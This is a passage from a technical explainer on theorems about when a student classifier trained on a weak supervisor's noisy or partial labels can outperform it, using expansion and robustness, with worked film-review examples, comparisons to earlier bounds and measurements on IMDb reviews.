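The minimum disagreement also limits how good a guarantee the theorem can give. A fully robust student has a disagreement of at least *ca*, so the bound is at least *a*(1 − c/2), which is never below *a*/2. The guarantee is weaker for a student that makes no mistakes, because it disagrees with the supervisor exactly where the supervisor is wrong. Then *d* = *a* and the bound is *a*(2 − 3c/2). With our numbers, the theorem guarantees only that this perfect student has an error of at most 0.13. Even as c approaches 1, the bound falls only to half the supervisor's error. When c is below ⅔, the bound is larger than the supervisor's error, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a perfect student is better than its supervisor.

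### The tighter version

Much of this slack comes from step 5, which assumes only that the student gets three-quarters of the correctly labelled inputs right. Lang and colleagues chose that fraction because the resulting condition held in their experiments. A student with a low error must get far more than three-quarters right, and the version of the theorem in their appendix, Theorem B.1, takes this into account. It defines

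c′ = c/(1 − a + ca)

and shows that

e ≤ [d − a(2c′ − 1) + 2c′a × n]/(1 − 2c′a).

This version requires only that *c* be positive, and the share of inputs at which the student disagrees or is not robust can be as high as 1 − *q* − *a*. A fully robust student has accuracy 1 − *e* = (1 − *a*)*g* + *ab*, and *g* is at most *b*/*c* by step 2. Together these give *b* ≥ *c*′(1 − *e*), and substituting this into step 4 gives the bound.

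The two versions differ considerably for the 1,000 reviews, where a = 0.2, c = 0.9 and c′ ≈ 0.918:

| Student | Disagreement | Theorem 4.1 | Theorem B.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully robust, corrects 180 of the 200 wrong labels and spoils none | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Not robust at 2% of inputs | 0.19 | 0.133 | 0.047 |
| Fully robust and always right | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.052 |

Theorem B.1 gives the exact error of the student in the top row. The perfect student gets a worse guarantee than that student because the bound depends on disagreement, and different students can have the same disagreement. A robust student could also reach a disagreement of 0.20 by spoiling about 26 correct labels and correcting about 174 wrong ones. That would leave about 52 errors, and the bound has to allow for them.

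As c approaches 1, the bound for a fully robust student becomes

e ≤ (d − a)/(1 − 2a),

which is zero for a perfect student. This is the formula for random label flips from the opening section, solved for the true error. When the wrong labels are spread evenly enough among the correct ones, a fixed error is as harmless as a random one.

Lang and colleagues show that c = 1 describes the co-training model that Blum and Mitchell studied in 1998. Each input has two parts, such as the words on a web page and the links pointing to it. The supervisor uses only one part and the student only the other. The two parts are independent once we know the right answer, so the supervisor is equally likely to be wrong whatever the student's part contains. If we call two inputs neighbours when the student's part is identical, the student is automatically robust because it cannot tell neighbours apart. The theorem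 then reproduces Blum and Mitchell's result exactly. Real supervisors and students rarely come this close to independence, since they usually read the same text, and lower values of c describe these less independent cases.

### Students that are robust only on average

Full robustness is hard for a neural network to achieve. A review may have thousands of paraphrases, and if even one of them changes the student's label, the review counts as non-robust. If every review had one such paraphrase, *n* would be 1 and Theorem 4.1 would not apply, even if the student gave both neighbours the same label in nearly every pair. Adversarial training can reduce the problem by searching for such inputs and training the student on them, but most work on weak supervision does not use it. Students outperform their supervisors without it, so a theory that depends on it would leave most of the observed cases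 unexplained.

Lang and colleagues therefore prove both versions of the theorem for students that are robust on average. Let γ be the probability that the student gives different labels to a random input and a random neighbour of that input. By Markov's inequality, the share of inputs at which the student is not η-robust is at most γ/η. For example, if γ = 0.0004 and η = 0.02, that share is at most 2%. If more than 2% of reviews each had more than 2% of their neighbours labelled differently from them, γ would be above 0.0004.

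Allowing exceptions creates a gap in the proof. Suppose each correctly labelled review has 50 equally likely neighbours, 49 with correct pseudolabels and one with a wrong pseudolabel. Ordinary expansion counts the wrongly labelled neighbour like any other. But a student can give that neighbour the wrong label and still be 0.02-robust at the review, because it gives the other 49 the same label as the review. If it does this for every such review, it copies all the supervisor's errors.

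*Robust expansion* closes the gap by counting only neighbours that the student cannot ignore in this way. The weight of a pair of neighbours is the product of their probabilities. To find the *η-robust neighbourhood size* of U in A, we consider every set of inputs that accounts for at least 1 − η of the weight between U and its neighbours, and take the smallest share of A that any of these sets contains. Robust expansion requires this size to exceed c × P(U | B) whenever P(U | B) exceeds q. With 50 neighbours and η = 0.02, leaving out every wrongly labelled neighbour keeps 98% of the weight, so the robust neighbourhood size is zero. With η = 0, robust expansion is the same as ordinary expansion.

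The theorem then holds with robust expansion in place of expansion and η-robust inputs in place of fully robust ones. In step 2 of the proof, the neighbours to which the student gives the same label now account for at least 1 − η of the weight, so they must include the robust neighbourhood.

A larger η counts more inputs as robust but lowers c. Suppose all 1,000 reviews are neighbours of one another and equally likely, so the 200 wrongly labelled ones carry 20% of the weight. With η = 0.02, a student can ignore 20 of them, which leaves 180 and makes c about 0.9. With η = 0.1, it can ignore 100, and c falls to about 0.5. To keep c at 0.9 and guarantee that at most 2% of inputs are non-robust, γ would have to be 0.0004 or less, meaning the student could treat a random pair of neighbours differently no more than 4 times in 10,000. Average-case robustness is more realistic than full robustness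 because it permits some bad neighbours everywhere, but it can still be a strict requirement when the supervisor's errors are a small share of each neighbourhood.

### Earlier bounds

The idea that neighbours can correct a wrong label comes from work on *self-training*, in which a model learns from labels produced by an earlier model. In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) assume that small sets of inputs have large neighbourhoods. Within each true class, any set of probability *p*, up to some maximum size, must have a neighbourhood of probability at least *cp*, or the whole class if *cp* is more than 1. The factor *c* is greater than 1 because a set counts as part of its own neighbourhood. They work mainly with images, and treat two images as neighbours if slightly altered versions of them coincide. The alterations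 include the standard transformations used to augment training data.

Their result concerns a student trained to do two things at once, to fit the pseudolabels and to give neighbours the same label. As Lang and colleagues restate it, if the pseudolabels are wrong on less than a third of each class and c is more than 3, then

student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × supervisor's error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ,

where μ is the share of inputs that have a neighbour with a different right answer. In the mixed graph of ten reviews, either wrongly labelled review has a neighbourhood of five, including itself, so c = 5. If no neighbours belong to different classes and the other class has the same structure, the student's error is at most half the supervisor's, or 10%. The actual error of the best robust student was zero.

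Wei and colleagues also explain why expansion can hold even though training examples are hardly ever neighbours. The assumption concerns all possible inputs, and a training set contains a tiny fraction of them. They illustrate this with BigGAN, a network that generates images. For images that a classifier got wrong, they searched everything the generator could produce and found close neighbours that the classifier got right. The nearest images in a training set of 100,000 were much further away. Training examples are therefore too far apart for a method that passes labels from one to the next. A neural network can still benefit from expansion because it learns a function that also covers the inputs in between. These examples cannot establish that every relevant set expands.

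Their bound is hard to use when the supervisor abstains. Lang and colleagues adapt it by counting every uncovered input as a mistake. Since mistakes must be less than a third of each class, the supervisor has to cover more than two-thirds of the inputs. If it is also wrong on 20% of the inputs it covers, the required coverage rises to more than 83%, whereas the film-review rule covers 6%. Theorem 4.1 has no such requirement because it applies only to covered inputs, and a companion theorem is for the uncovered ones.

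Lang and colleagues also adapt the argument to covered inputs alone, which allows a more direct comparison. Expansion then runs in the opposite direction, from wrongly labelled inputs to correctly labelled ones, and c must be greater than a/(1 − a). To see why, suppose each of the two wrongly labelled reviews had only one correctly labelled neighbour. A robust student could get both reviews in a pair right or both wrong, and would disagree with the rule once either way, so training would not favour the right answers. With two of ten labels wrong, c is 0.25 in this case, which equals a/(1 − a). Training favours the correct labels only if the wrongly labelled reviews have more correctly labelled neighbours than this.

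When its conditions hold, the adapted bound can be the tighter one. It is

e ≤ d − a + 2qa + 2n.

Consider the student with a disagreement of 0.19 and *n* = 0.02. If c is 0.9 in this direction and q = 0.02, the bound is 0.038, compared with 0.047 from Theorem B.1. But this bound applies to far fewer students. With these values, the share of inputs at which the student disagrees or is not robust can be at most about 21%, compared with up to 78% under Theorem B.1 for the same q. A perfect student would already disagree on 20%. The threshold on c also matters in practice, since the film reviews did not meet it for one of the two classes.

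The bound of Fu and colleagues from the opening section, 4a(1 − a) on covered inputs, cannot show any correction. It compares the right answer with an estimate of how likely each class is given the rule's output. If the rule is wrong 20% of the time in both classes and its output is "negative", the estimate is 80% negative and 20% positive. For a review that really is negative, these two probabilities are each off by 0.2, or 0.4 in total. For a positive review that the rule has mislabelled, they are each off by 0.8, or 1.6 in total. The average over covered reviews is

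0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.64,

which is 4a(1 − a) for a = 0.2. The full bound also adds the student's disagreement, which Lang and colleagues leave out to give the bound its best chance. Even so, 4a(1 − a) is greater than *a* whenever *a* is below ¾. The figure is 0.64 for a student that copies the rule and also for one that is always right, because nothing in it depends on which functions the student can learn or how it treats similar inputs.

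### When the errors cluster

The theorem's main weakness is that expansion fails when wrongly labelled points have mostly wrongly labelled neighbours. In the clustered graph, c is zero, and both versions of the theorem reduce to the triangle inequality. Systematic errors can easily have this structure. If a supervisor misreads irony, it will mislabel an ironic review and probably most of its paraphrases.

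When only some of the wrong labels are clustered together, the student can still improve on its supervisor, but by less. Suppose 100 of the 200 wrongly labelled reviews are ironic and have no correctly labelled neighbours, while the other 100 are well mixed with the correct ones. Then c can be at most about 0.5. A robust student that copies the ironic errors and corrects the rest has a disagreement of 0.10 and a true error of 0.10. Theorem B.1 bounds this student's error at 0.10 and Theorem 4.1 bounds it at 0.15, so both show that it is better than its supervisor. Neither theorem can show this for a perfect student, which has a disagreement of 0.20. Training on the pseudolabels would also favour the student that copies the ironic errors, because its disagreement is lower.

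Expansion can also be seen as a limit on how robust the supervisor is. If two neighbours have the same right answer but only one has a correct pseudolabel, the supervisor has given different labels to similar inputs. A supervisor that always labelled neighbours alike would produce no such pairs, so the expansion parameter c would be zero. The student can therefore correct its supervisor in this way only if it is more consistent across neighbours than the supervisor is. A keyword rule is easy to improve on because replacing one word can change its label. A small language model that recognizes paraphrases might be more accurate than the rule but leave fewer mistakes that the student can correct, because its mistakes would extend to whole neighbourhoods.

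A different choice of neighbourhood can sometimes break up a cluster, because the theorem allows any symmetric definition. If neighbours are reviews with a similar meaning, an ironic complaint may be close to many literal ones that the supervisor labelled correctly. The student must then be robust over this wider neighbourhood, which requires a representation that places ironic and literal complaints together. A stronger student has its advantage here, since nothing else in the theorem requires it to be larger or better trained than its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on the same definitions and traces expansion to inputs that contain both easy and hard patterns.

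However, wider neighbourhoods may include reviews with different correct labels. An accurate student then has to label some neighbours differently, so it cannot be fully robust there. If 10% of the negative reviews had a positive neighbour, even a perfect student would have *n* = 0.1. With *a* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.9, its bound in Theorem 4.1 would rise from 0.13 to about 0.197, barely below the supervisor's error of 0.20.

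## Labelling inputs on which the supervisor abstains

Neighbours can also link the supervisor's labels to inputs it never labelled. If we delete "incredible" from the negative review that calls watching the film "an incredible burden", the keyword rule abstains. The shortened review is a neighbour of both the original, which the rule labels wrongly, and the version with "a horrible burden", which it labels correctly. A robust student gives all three the same label, so its labels on the two covered reviews constrain its label on the uncovered one.

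### Why importance weighting fails

*Importance weighting* is a common remedy when training inputs differ from the inputs a model will receive later. It gives each training example a weight equal to its probability in the later data divided by its probability in the training data. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, mention a task in which half the vehicles in the training images are cars and half are motorcycles, while the later images contain 10% cars and 90% motorcycles. A weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 on each car and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 on each motorcycle corrects the proportions. But if the training images contained no motorcycles, weighting could not correct the proportions because there would be no motorcycle examples to weight.

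The keyword rule creates this problem for every uncovered review. A review that contains one of the two words has probability zero among the uncovered reviews, so its weight is zero. The uncovered reviews themselves have no labels to weight. Lang and colleagues rule out importance weighting for this reason. They need an assumption that connects covered and uncovered reviews, and they again use expansion.

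### Ten uncovered reviews

In the mixed graph of the previous section, ten covered negative reviews formed two groups, each with four correct pseudolabels and one wrong one. Now add five uncovered negative reviews to each group, and make each of them a neighbour of every covered review in its group. A fully robust student still has three kinds of option:

| Groups that the student labels negative | Disagreements on the ten covered reviews | Errors on the ten uncovered reviews |
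|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 0 |
| One | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 8 | 10 |

Training depends only on the middle column. It still favours the student with no errors on the uncovered reviews, because a robust student that mislabels an uncovered review also mislabels the covered ones around it.

### The theorem

Theorem 4.2 of Lang and colleagues again considers one true class at a time. As before, *a* is the share of covered inputs with a wrong pseudolabel and *d* is the student's disagreement on covered inputs. Let *u* be the student's true error on uncovered inputs, and let *n* now be the share of uncovered inputs at which it is not fully robust. The conditions are:

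- *a* is above 0 and below one half.
- For the students in the hypothesis class, the sets of uncovered inputs that they get wrong and at which they are robust satisfy (c, q)-expansion to the correctly labelled covered inputs.
- The sets of uncovered inputs that they get right and at which they are robust satisfy (c, q)-expansion to the wrongly labelled covered inputs.
- The student belongs to the class, and d + n < c(1 − q − a).

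The conclusion is that

u ≤ n × (1 + a/(1 − 2a)) + max(q, (d − ca)/(c(1 − 2a))).

The proof is short for a fully robust student:

1. The student gets a share *u* of the uncovered inputs wrong. By expansion, their neighbours include at least a share *cu* of the correctly labelled covered inputs. The student mislabels these too, so it disagrees with their pseudolabels.
2. It gets the remaining 1 − *u* right. Their neighbours include at least a share *c*(1 − *u*) of the wrongly labelled covered inputs. The student is right on these, so it disagrees with their pseudolabels as well.
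3. The two kinds of disagreement fall on different inputs, so *d* ≥ c[(1 − a)u + a(1 − u)]. Solving for *u* gives the bound.

Suppose a = 0.2, c = 0.9, q = 0.05 and a fully robust student disagrees with 26% of the pseudolabels. The last condition allows a disagreement of up to 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, so the theorem applies and gives

u ≤ (0.26 − 0.18)/(0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.15.

Random guessing would have an error of 0.5. If the student were not robust at 2% of the uncovered reviews, the bound would rise by about 0.027.

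The bound is never below *q*, because mistakes that make up a share *q* or less of the uncovered inputs may have no covered neighbours. The limit on *d* + *n* excludes students that get almost every uncovered input wrong. Such a student gets too few right for step 2 to apply, but by step 1 it would disagree with most of the correct pseudolabels.

The share of reviews that the rule covers does not appear in the theorem. With the same numbers, Theorem B.1 from the previous section also bounds the error on covered reviews at about 0.15. If both classes had these values, the error bound over all reviews would be about 0.15, whether the rule covered 6% of them or 60%. But the theorem uses the disagreement over all covered reviews. A rule with low coverage supplies fewer training examples, and with few examples the disagreement measured in training may be much lower than the disagreement over all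 covered reviews.

The theorem also explains why the bag-of-words student from the opening section fails. It never disagrees with the rule, whereas a fully robust student would need a disagreement of at least *ca* = 0.18. It avoids this disagreement by changing its answer whenever a paraphrase replaces "horrible" with "incredible". It is therefore not robust at uncovered reviews that have some neighbours containing one word and some containing the other. If most uncovered reviews have such neighbours, *n* is too large for the theorem to apply.

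### Why neighbours with wrong labels help

It may seem odd to require neighbours among the wrongly labelled inputs. Theorem B.3, in the appendix of Lang and colleagues, drops this requirement and assumes only expansion to the correctly labelled ones. It gives

u ≤ n + max(q, d/(c(1 − a))).

For the student with a disagreement of 0.26, this is 0.26/0.72 ≈ 0.36 instead of 0.15.

To see where the difference comes from, suppose the rule covers 1,000 negative reviews, 800 with correct pseudolabels and 200 with wrong ones, and the student disagrees with 260 of these labels. Without further information, all 260 could be correct labels that the student rejects because of its mistakes on uncovered reviews. Those mistakes could then make up 260/(0.9 × 800), or 36%, of the uncovered reviews. But if the uncovered reviews that the student gets right also have wrongly labelled neighbours, many of the 260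 disagreements must be corrections. At the limit of Theorem 4.2, about 153 are corrections and 107 are new errors.

The difference is largest for a perfect student, which disagrees only with the 200 wrong labels. Theorem 4.2 gives it a bound of 0.05, the value of *q*, and Theorem B.3 gives 0.28. Even with c = 1, the bound from Theorem B.3 could not go below 0.25, because it counts the student's corrections as possible mistakes.

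Lang and colleagues also prove a version with separate expansion parameters, c₁ for the correctly labelled inputs and c₂ for the wrongly labelled ones. For a fully robust student, the second term in the maximum becomes

(d − c₂a)/(c₁ − (c₁ + c₂)a).

When c₁ and c₂ are both 0.9, our bound is 0.15. Halving only c₂ raises it to 0.27, and halving only c₁ raises it to 0.44, so connections to correct labels matter more here. When c₂ = 0, the formula becomes that of Theorem B.3.

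### What the bound is sensitive to

The following bounds are for a fully robust student, with a = 0.2 and q = 0.05:

| Disagreement | c | Theorem 4.2 | Theorem B.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| 0.26 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| 0.26 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 0.26 | 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| 0.26 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

When c = 0.9 and the bound in Theorem 4.2 is above *q*, each extra percentage point of disagreement adds about 1.9 points to the bound. If *a* were 0.4, each point would add 5.6, because wrong labels would be nearly as common as correct ones and we could learn little from disagreement about which labels the student had changed. The bound also rises quickly as *c* falls. At a disagreement of 0.26, it is no better than random guessing once *c* is below about 0.52. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on *a*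 and *c*, which we cannot measure without correct labels.

### Co-training as a special case

With c = 1, q = 0 and a fully robust student, Theorem 4.2 becomes

u ≤ (d − a)/(1 − 2a).

Lang and colleagues show that this bound and the matching one for covered inputs both follow from the co-training model in Blum and Mitchell's *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (1998). The independence assumption in that model also applies to abstaining, so within a true class the student errs at the same rate on correctly labelled, wrongly labelled and uncovered inputs. If *a* is 0.2 and *d* is 0.26, the student's error is 10% on all three.

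Blum and Mitchell instead treated abstention as a negative label. Suppose half of a set of web pages are course home pages, the word "handouts" appears on 10% of all pages, and 70% of the pages with that word are course home pages. If we label a page positive when it contains the word and negative otherwise, we mislabel 86% of the course pages and 6% of the others. Blum and Mitchell prove that a student that can learn from random label errors can still succeed, provided the two error rates add up to less than 1. Here they add up to 0.92. Changing about 44% of the negative labels to positive at random makes the error rate about 48% in both classes. The labels are then barely better than coin flips, but the student uses only the links pointing to each page, and the errors are independent of those links, so they average out with enough pages.

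The same approach would fail for film reviews if the student could see the word that produced the label. Blum and Mitchell also thought their theorem made independence look less plausible, since independence would let a very weak clue produce an accurate classifier from unlabelled data alone. Their experiment was more cautious. They trained one classifier on the words of 12 labelled pages and another on the words in links to those pages. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier labelled only the one positive and three negative pages it was most confident about, and both then trained on the enlarged set. Averaged over five random splits of 1,051 pages, the error of the two classifiers combined fell from 11.1% to 5.0%. The classifier that used links improved much less, from 12.4% to 11.6%.

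### Reaching inputs in several steps

*Co-Training and Expansion* (Balcan, Blum and Yang, 2004) replaced the independence assumption with a form of expansion. Its two learners each answer "positive" or "don't know", so one can teach the other only on inputs where exactly one of them is confident. Balcan and colleagues assume that, among the truly positive inputs, such inputs are at least ε times as common as those on which both learners are confident or those on which neither is, whichever is rarer. Without an assumption like this, the learners could get stuck with most inputs still unlabelled.

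Independence is much stronger, because even a tiny set of confident labels then spreads to almost the whole class in one round. Balcan and colleagues give an example in which each cluster of inputs in one view corresponds to only three clusters in the other. A label spreads to those three clusters, then to the clusters connected to them, and so on. They prove that repeated co-training still reaches any desired accuracy, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε. However, they assume that neither learner is ever confident and wrong.

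Theorem 4.2 counts only direct neighbours. A student that is robust everywhere also gives the same label to neighbours of neighbours, so we could extend the theorem by including them in each neighbourhood, but errors accumulate over several steps. Balcan and colleagues roughly estimate this effect when the two views imply different answers on a fraction η of inputs. While coverage is low, each doubling of the confident positives also doubles the negatives wrongly marked positive, and adds new ones equal to η times the previous coverage of positives. If the classes are equally large and coverage grows from 1% to 32% in five doublings, about 2.4% of the confident labels are wrong when η = 0.01, and 20% when η = 0.1. Once most positives have labels, purity falls faster because the remaining growth is mostly among negatives.

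### Domain adaptation

Researchers in *domain adaptation* study how a model trained on one distribution, the source, performs on another, the target. Covered inputs can serve as the source and uncovered ones as the target. Ben-David and others proved that the target error is at most the sum of the source error, a distance between the two distributions, and the error of the best single classifier on both.

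The distance depends on what the student can represent. For a hypothesis class F, the *FΔF distance* is, up to a constant factor, the largest difference between how often two functions in F disagree on the source and how often they disagree on the target. For the bag-of-words class, it is as large as possible. Two students can have the same large weights on "incredible" and "horrible" and no weight on other words, but with a small constant added to every score, positive in one and negative in the other. They agree on every covered review and disagree on every uncovered one. Robustness rules out such pairs when uncovered inputs have enough covered neighbours. Lang and colleagues therefore suggest that good expansion and robust students make the distance small, though they call the connection imprecise. Their theorem also allows for wrong labels in the source, whereas the Ben-David bound starts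 from the true source error.

Many methods try to reduce the distance by training a representation in which source and target have similar distributions. Cai and colleagues point out that this does not control the third term of the bound. A representation could place positive uncovered reviews among negative covered ones, and negative uncovered reviews among positive covered ones. The distributions would then match perfectly, but no classifier could classify both accurately.

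Cai and colleagues instead divide source and target into matching groups, such as pictures of poodles in the source and labradors in the target, with the same right answer ("dog") in each pair. The supervisor may be wrong on every target input. In each source group, though, the right label must be more common than any other by a margin γ. Among the functions that are inconsistent with a neighbour on at most a share μ of inputs, the training procedure picks the one that disagrees least with the supervisor on the source. The true labelling must itself meet this limit. If every set that makes up at most half of a matched pair of groups has a neighbourhood at least *c* times as large, or covering the whole pair, with *c* above 1, then

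target error ≤ max((c + 1)/(c − 1), 3) × 8rμ/γ,

where *r* is the largest ratio of a group's share of the target to its share of the source. With c = 2, r = 1 and a margin of 0.6, which corresponds to 20% wrong labels in two classes, the bound is 40μ. This is 4% if μ = 0.001 and 40% if μ = 0.01.

The bound goes to zero with μ even if the supervisor makes many mistakes, but it requires a student that is almost perfectly robust. Lang and colleagues use robust expansion to extend Theorem 4.2 to students that are robust only on average. In experiments on image datasets with new subpopulations in the target, Cai and colleagues found that training for consistency across altered images outperformed distribution matching by over 8%. This supports their general approach but doesn't test whether the groups expand as the theorem requires.

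### Letting the supervisor abstain when unsure

The keyword rule abstains on most reviews because they contain none of its keywords, but a user can also make a supervisor abstain by discarding its low-confidence labels. Lang and colleagues note that several methods for learning from language models' labels keep only a confident subset. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester made an early theoretical case for this in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, where they proved an error bound that justifies using rules that label only part of the data.

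Suppose a supervisor mislabels 20% of 1,000 negative reviews, 10% of the half it is confident about and 30% of the rest. If we keep every label and *c* = 0.9, Theorem B.1 bounds the error of a perfect student at about 0.052. If we discard the labels on the unsure half, the supervisor's error on covered reviews falls to 10% and the student's bound there falls to about 0.022, assuming *c* does not change. Theorem 4.2 then bounds the student's error on the other 500 reviews. If *c* between them and the covered reviews is 0.8, their bound is 0.05, the value of *q*, and the average bound over all reviews is about 0.036. If *c* is 0.5, their bound is 0.125 and the average is about 0.074, which is higher than the 0.052 from keeping every label. The two choices give the same average bound when *c* is about 0.6.

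Abstaining on low confidence may well reduce *c*. A language model that has low confidence on an ironic review will probably have low confidence on its paraphrases too, so discarding those labels leaves the whole neighbourhood uncovered. The keyword rule is less accurate, but a paraphrase can easily add or remove one of the rule's two words, so many uncovered reviews have covered neighbours.

Inputs with no covered neighbours get no guarantee. If these make up 30% of the uncovered negative reviews, a robust student could get all of them wrong without any extra disagreement. If the hypothesis class contains such a student, the expansion condition requires *q* to be at least 0.3, so the bound is also at least 0.3. As with the isolated covered reviews in the previous section, *q* can be smaller only if no student in the class can mislabel just these reviews.

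Blum and Mitchell analyse a learner that labels an input only if a chain of inputs with shared parts connects it to a labelled one, and otherwise answers "I don't know". If the inputs form ten equally large connected groups and 20 randomly chosen inputs have labels, the chance that a new input belongs to a group without any label is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An ordinary student answers on those inputs too, and its disagreement with the supervisor does not show whether those answers are right.

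## Measuring expansion on movie reviews

The worked examples in the last two sections used made-up values of the expansion parameter *c*. Lang and colleagues tried to measure it on IMDb film reviews to find out whether the theorems' assumptions are plausible. Their supervisor is the keyword rule, which labels a review by whichever of its two words occurs more often and abstains if the counts are equal. Their students are linear classifiers on SentenceBERT's numerical representations, or *embeddings*. The measurement requires correct labels, so someone who has only the rule can't use it.

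### The missing neighbours

For pseudolabel correction, each student defines a set U, which contains the correctly labelled reviews in one true class that the student gets right and at which it is robust. The student's expansion ratio is

(share of wrongly labelled reviews with a neighbour in U) / (share of correctly labelled reviews in U),

and *c* is the smallest ratio among all the students in the hypothesis class whose set U is larger than *q*.

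The denominator is easy to estimate by running the student on a sample of correctly labelled reviews. The numerator is harder to estimate because reviews in a sample, like the training images that Wei and colleagues examined, are almost never neighbours. People hardly ever paraphrase each other's reviews, so a graph of the sample may have no edges, which would make the estimated ratio zero whatever the true value of *c*.

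Lang and colleagues avoid this problem with a *neighbourhood oracle*, a procedure that rewrites a review as a neighbour of the required kind. If the new text belongs to U, the original review has a neighbour in U, but if it doesn't, the original may still have another neighbour that does. As long as its rewrites are genuine neighbours, the oracle can therefore make the numerator too small but not too large. For example, if 90 of 100 wrongly labelled reviews have a neighbour in U and the oracle finds one for 80 of them, the estimated share is 0.8 instead of 0.9.

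### The procedure

1. Lang and colleagues define the neighbours of a review as the texts that a pretrained paraphrasing model can produce from it.
2. To find an uncovered neighbour, they run the paraphrasing model but prevent it from ever generating "incredible" or "horrible". "An incredible burden" becomes "a burden".
3. To get from a wrongly labelled review to a correctly labelled one, they then ask GPT-4 to paraphrase a randomly chosen sentence of the uncovered version and include the word that fits the true sentiment. "A burden" becomes "a horrible burden". A classifier trained on correct labels checks that the sentiment has stayed the same, and they try again if it has not.
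4. They train five students, each on a different random 80% of the covered training reviews, or about 1,200 reviews. The other 20% decide when to stop training. These reviews also have only the rule's labels, so no correct label influences the students.
5. They compute the ratio for each student and keep the smallest as their estimate of *c*. They put this into the error bound together with the largest disagreement from the five runs.

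If we leave robustness aside, the ratio in step 5 is the student's accuracy on the rewritten versions of the wrongly labelled reviews divided by its accuracy on the correctly labelled ones. A student that is right on 82% of the rewrites and 97% of the correctly labelled reviews has a ratio of about 0.85.

### Why five students

Ideally, the search would cover every set that has to expand. If that meant every subset, a sample of only 100 reviews would have about 10³⁰ to check. Lang and colleagues cite a 1981 proof that checking whether they all expand is *coNP-complete*. A negative answer to such a problem is easy to verify, here by pointing to one subset with too few neighbours. But no known algorithm can decide every large case in a reasonable time, and such an algorithm would also solve many other problems that most computer scientists think are intractable.

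The theorems need only the sets that students in the hypothesis class produce, so a finite sample can represent all the relevant sets at once. Theorem 5.1 of Lang and colleagues shows that, with high probability, the measured ratio exceeds the true one by at most an amount proportional to √(V/N), up to logarithmic factors, for every student simultaneously. Here N is the number of wrongly labelled reviews in the sample, and V is the *VC dimension* of the family of sets, the largest number of inputs that the family can split in every possible way. For sets of mistakes, V is no larger than the VC dimension of the students.

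The constants are large, however. Let *s* be the smallest share of the correctly labelled reviews that any of the sets can make up, and let *m* be the total sample size. If the sample has N/*s* correctly labelled reviews, the formula in their appendix limits the overestimate, with probability 1 − δ, to

20 × √[(V ln(5.44m/V) + ln(8/δ)) / (Ns²)].

The SentenceBERT model in this experiment produces 768 numbers per text, so linear classifiers on it have a VC dimension of 769. With *s* = 0.75, limiting the overestimate to 0.1 with 95% probability would take around 900 million mislabelled reviews. Only about 100 of the 25,000 reviews in the IMDb test set are negative reviews that the rule mislabels. Theorem 5.1 therefore shows that expansion can be checked from finite data in principle, but it gives no useful guarantee for this experiment. For a single student chosen in advance, 100 reviews are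 enough for a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.04 in the numerator.

Even with enough data, finding the student with the smallest ratio could take too long. Lang and colleagues leave open whether an efficient method exists for the restricted family of sets. They retrain on random subsets instead of doing a full search.

### Results on covered reviews

| Covered reviews | Measured *c* | Supervisor's error | Disagreement | Bound | Student's error |
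|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative (label 0) | 0.848 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Positive (label 1) | 0.497 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The bounds come from Theorem B.1, the tighter of the two versions for covered inputs. For negative reviews, *c*′ is 0.848/(0.89 + 0.848 × 0.11) ≈ 0.862, and with the robustness term left out, the bound is

(0.12 − 0.11 × 0.725)/(1 − 0.190) ≈ 0.05.

This is less than half the rule's error, and the students did correct the rule on negative reviews. On positive reviews, the bound is higher than the rule's error, so it does not guarantee correction. The worst student was slightly less accurate than the rule on these reviews.

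If we treat the figures in each row as one run, we can work out which labels the student changed. Out of 1,000 negative reviews, the student changes 120 labels, correcting about 95 of the rule's 110 mistakes and spoiling about 25 correct labels. Out of 1,000 positive reviews, it changes 290 labels, correcting about 135 of 330 mistakes but spoiling about 155 correct labels. Nearly 80% of the changes to negative reviews are improvements, compared with fewer than half of the changes to positive reviews.

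The result for positive reviews is less clear-cut than the table suggests, because the table shows the worst of five runs. The students' average accuracy was 69.1%, two points above the rule's 67.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. A bound above the supervisor's error also does not imply failure. With the same disagreement, the bound would have fallen below 0.33 if *c* had been above about 0.56. The true value of *c* could be that high, since the oracle misses some neighbours.

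The bound that Lang and colleagues adapted from Wei and colleagues requires expansion in the opposite direction, which they also measured. For negative reviews, the ratio was 0.17, above the required minimum of 0.12. For positive reviews, it was 0.32, well below the required 0.49, so the adapted bound does not apply to them.

### Results on uncovered reviews

For uncovered reviews, Lang and colleagues estimated separate expansion parameters, *c*₁ for neighbours with correct pseudolabels and *c*₂ for neighbours with wrong ones.

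| Uncovered reviews | *c*₁ (to correct labels) | *c*₂ (to wrong labels) | Bound | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative (label 0) | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Positive (label 1) | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

Both bounds are below the 0.5 error expected from random guessing, and both errors are below their bounds. If we ignore the wrongly labelled neighbours and use Theorem B.3, the bounds rise to about 0.84 and 0.58, which are worse than random guessing.

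The value of 0.16 is the ratio of the student's error on correctly labelled reviews whose keyword the oracle has removed to its error on ordinary uncovered reviews. If a student is wrong on 14% of ordinary uncovered negative reviews, a ratio of 0.16 means it is wrong on only about 2% of the altered ones. One likely reason for the lower error is that a review calling a film horrible usually contains other complaints, so it is still easy to classify without that word.

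The low value does make the bound fragile. With *a* = 0.11, its denominator is

c₁ − (c₁ + c₂)a = 0.16 − 1.14 × 0.11 ≈ 0.035,

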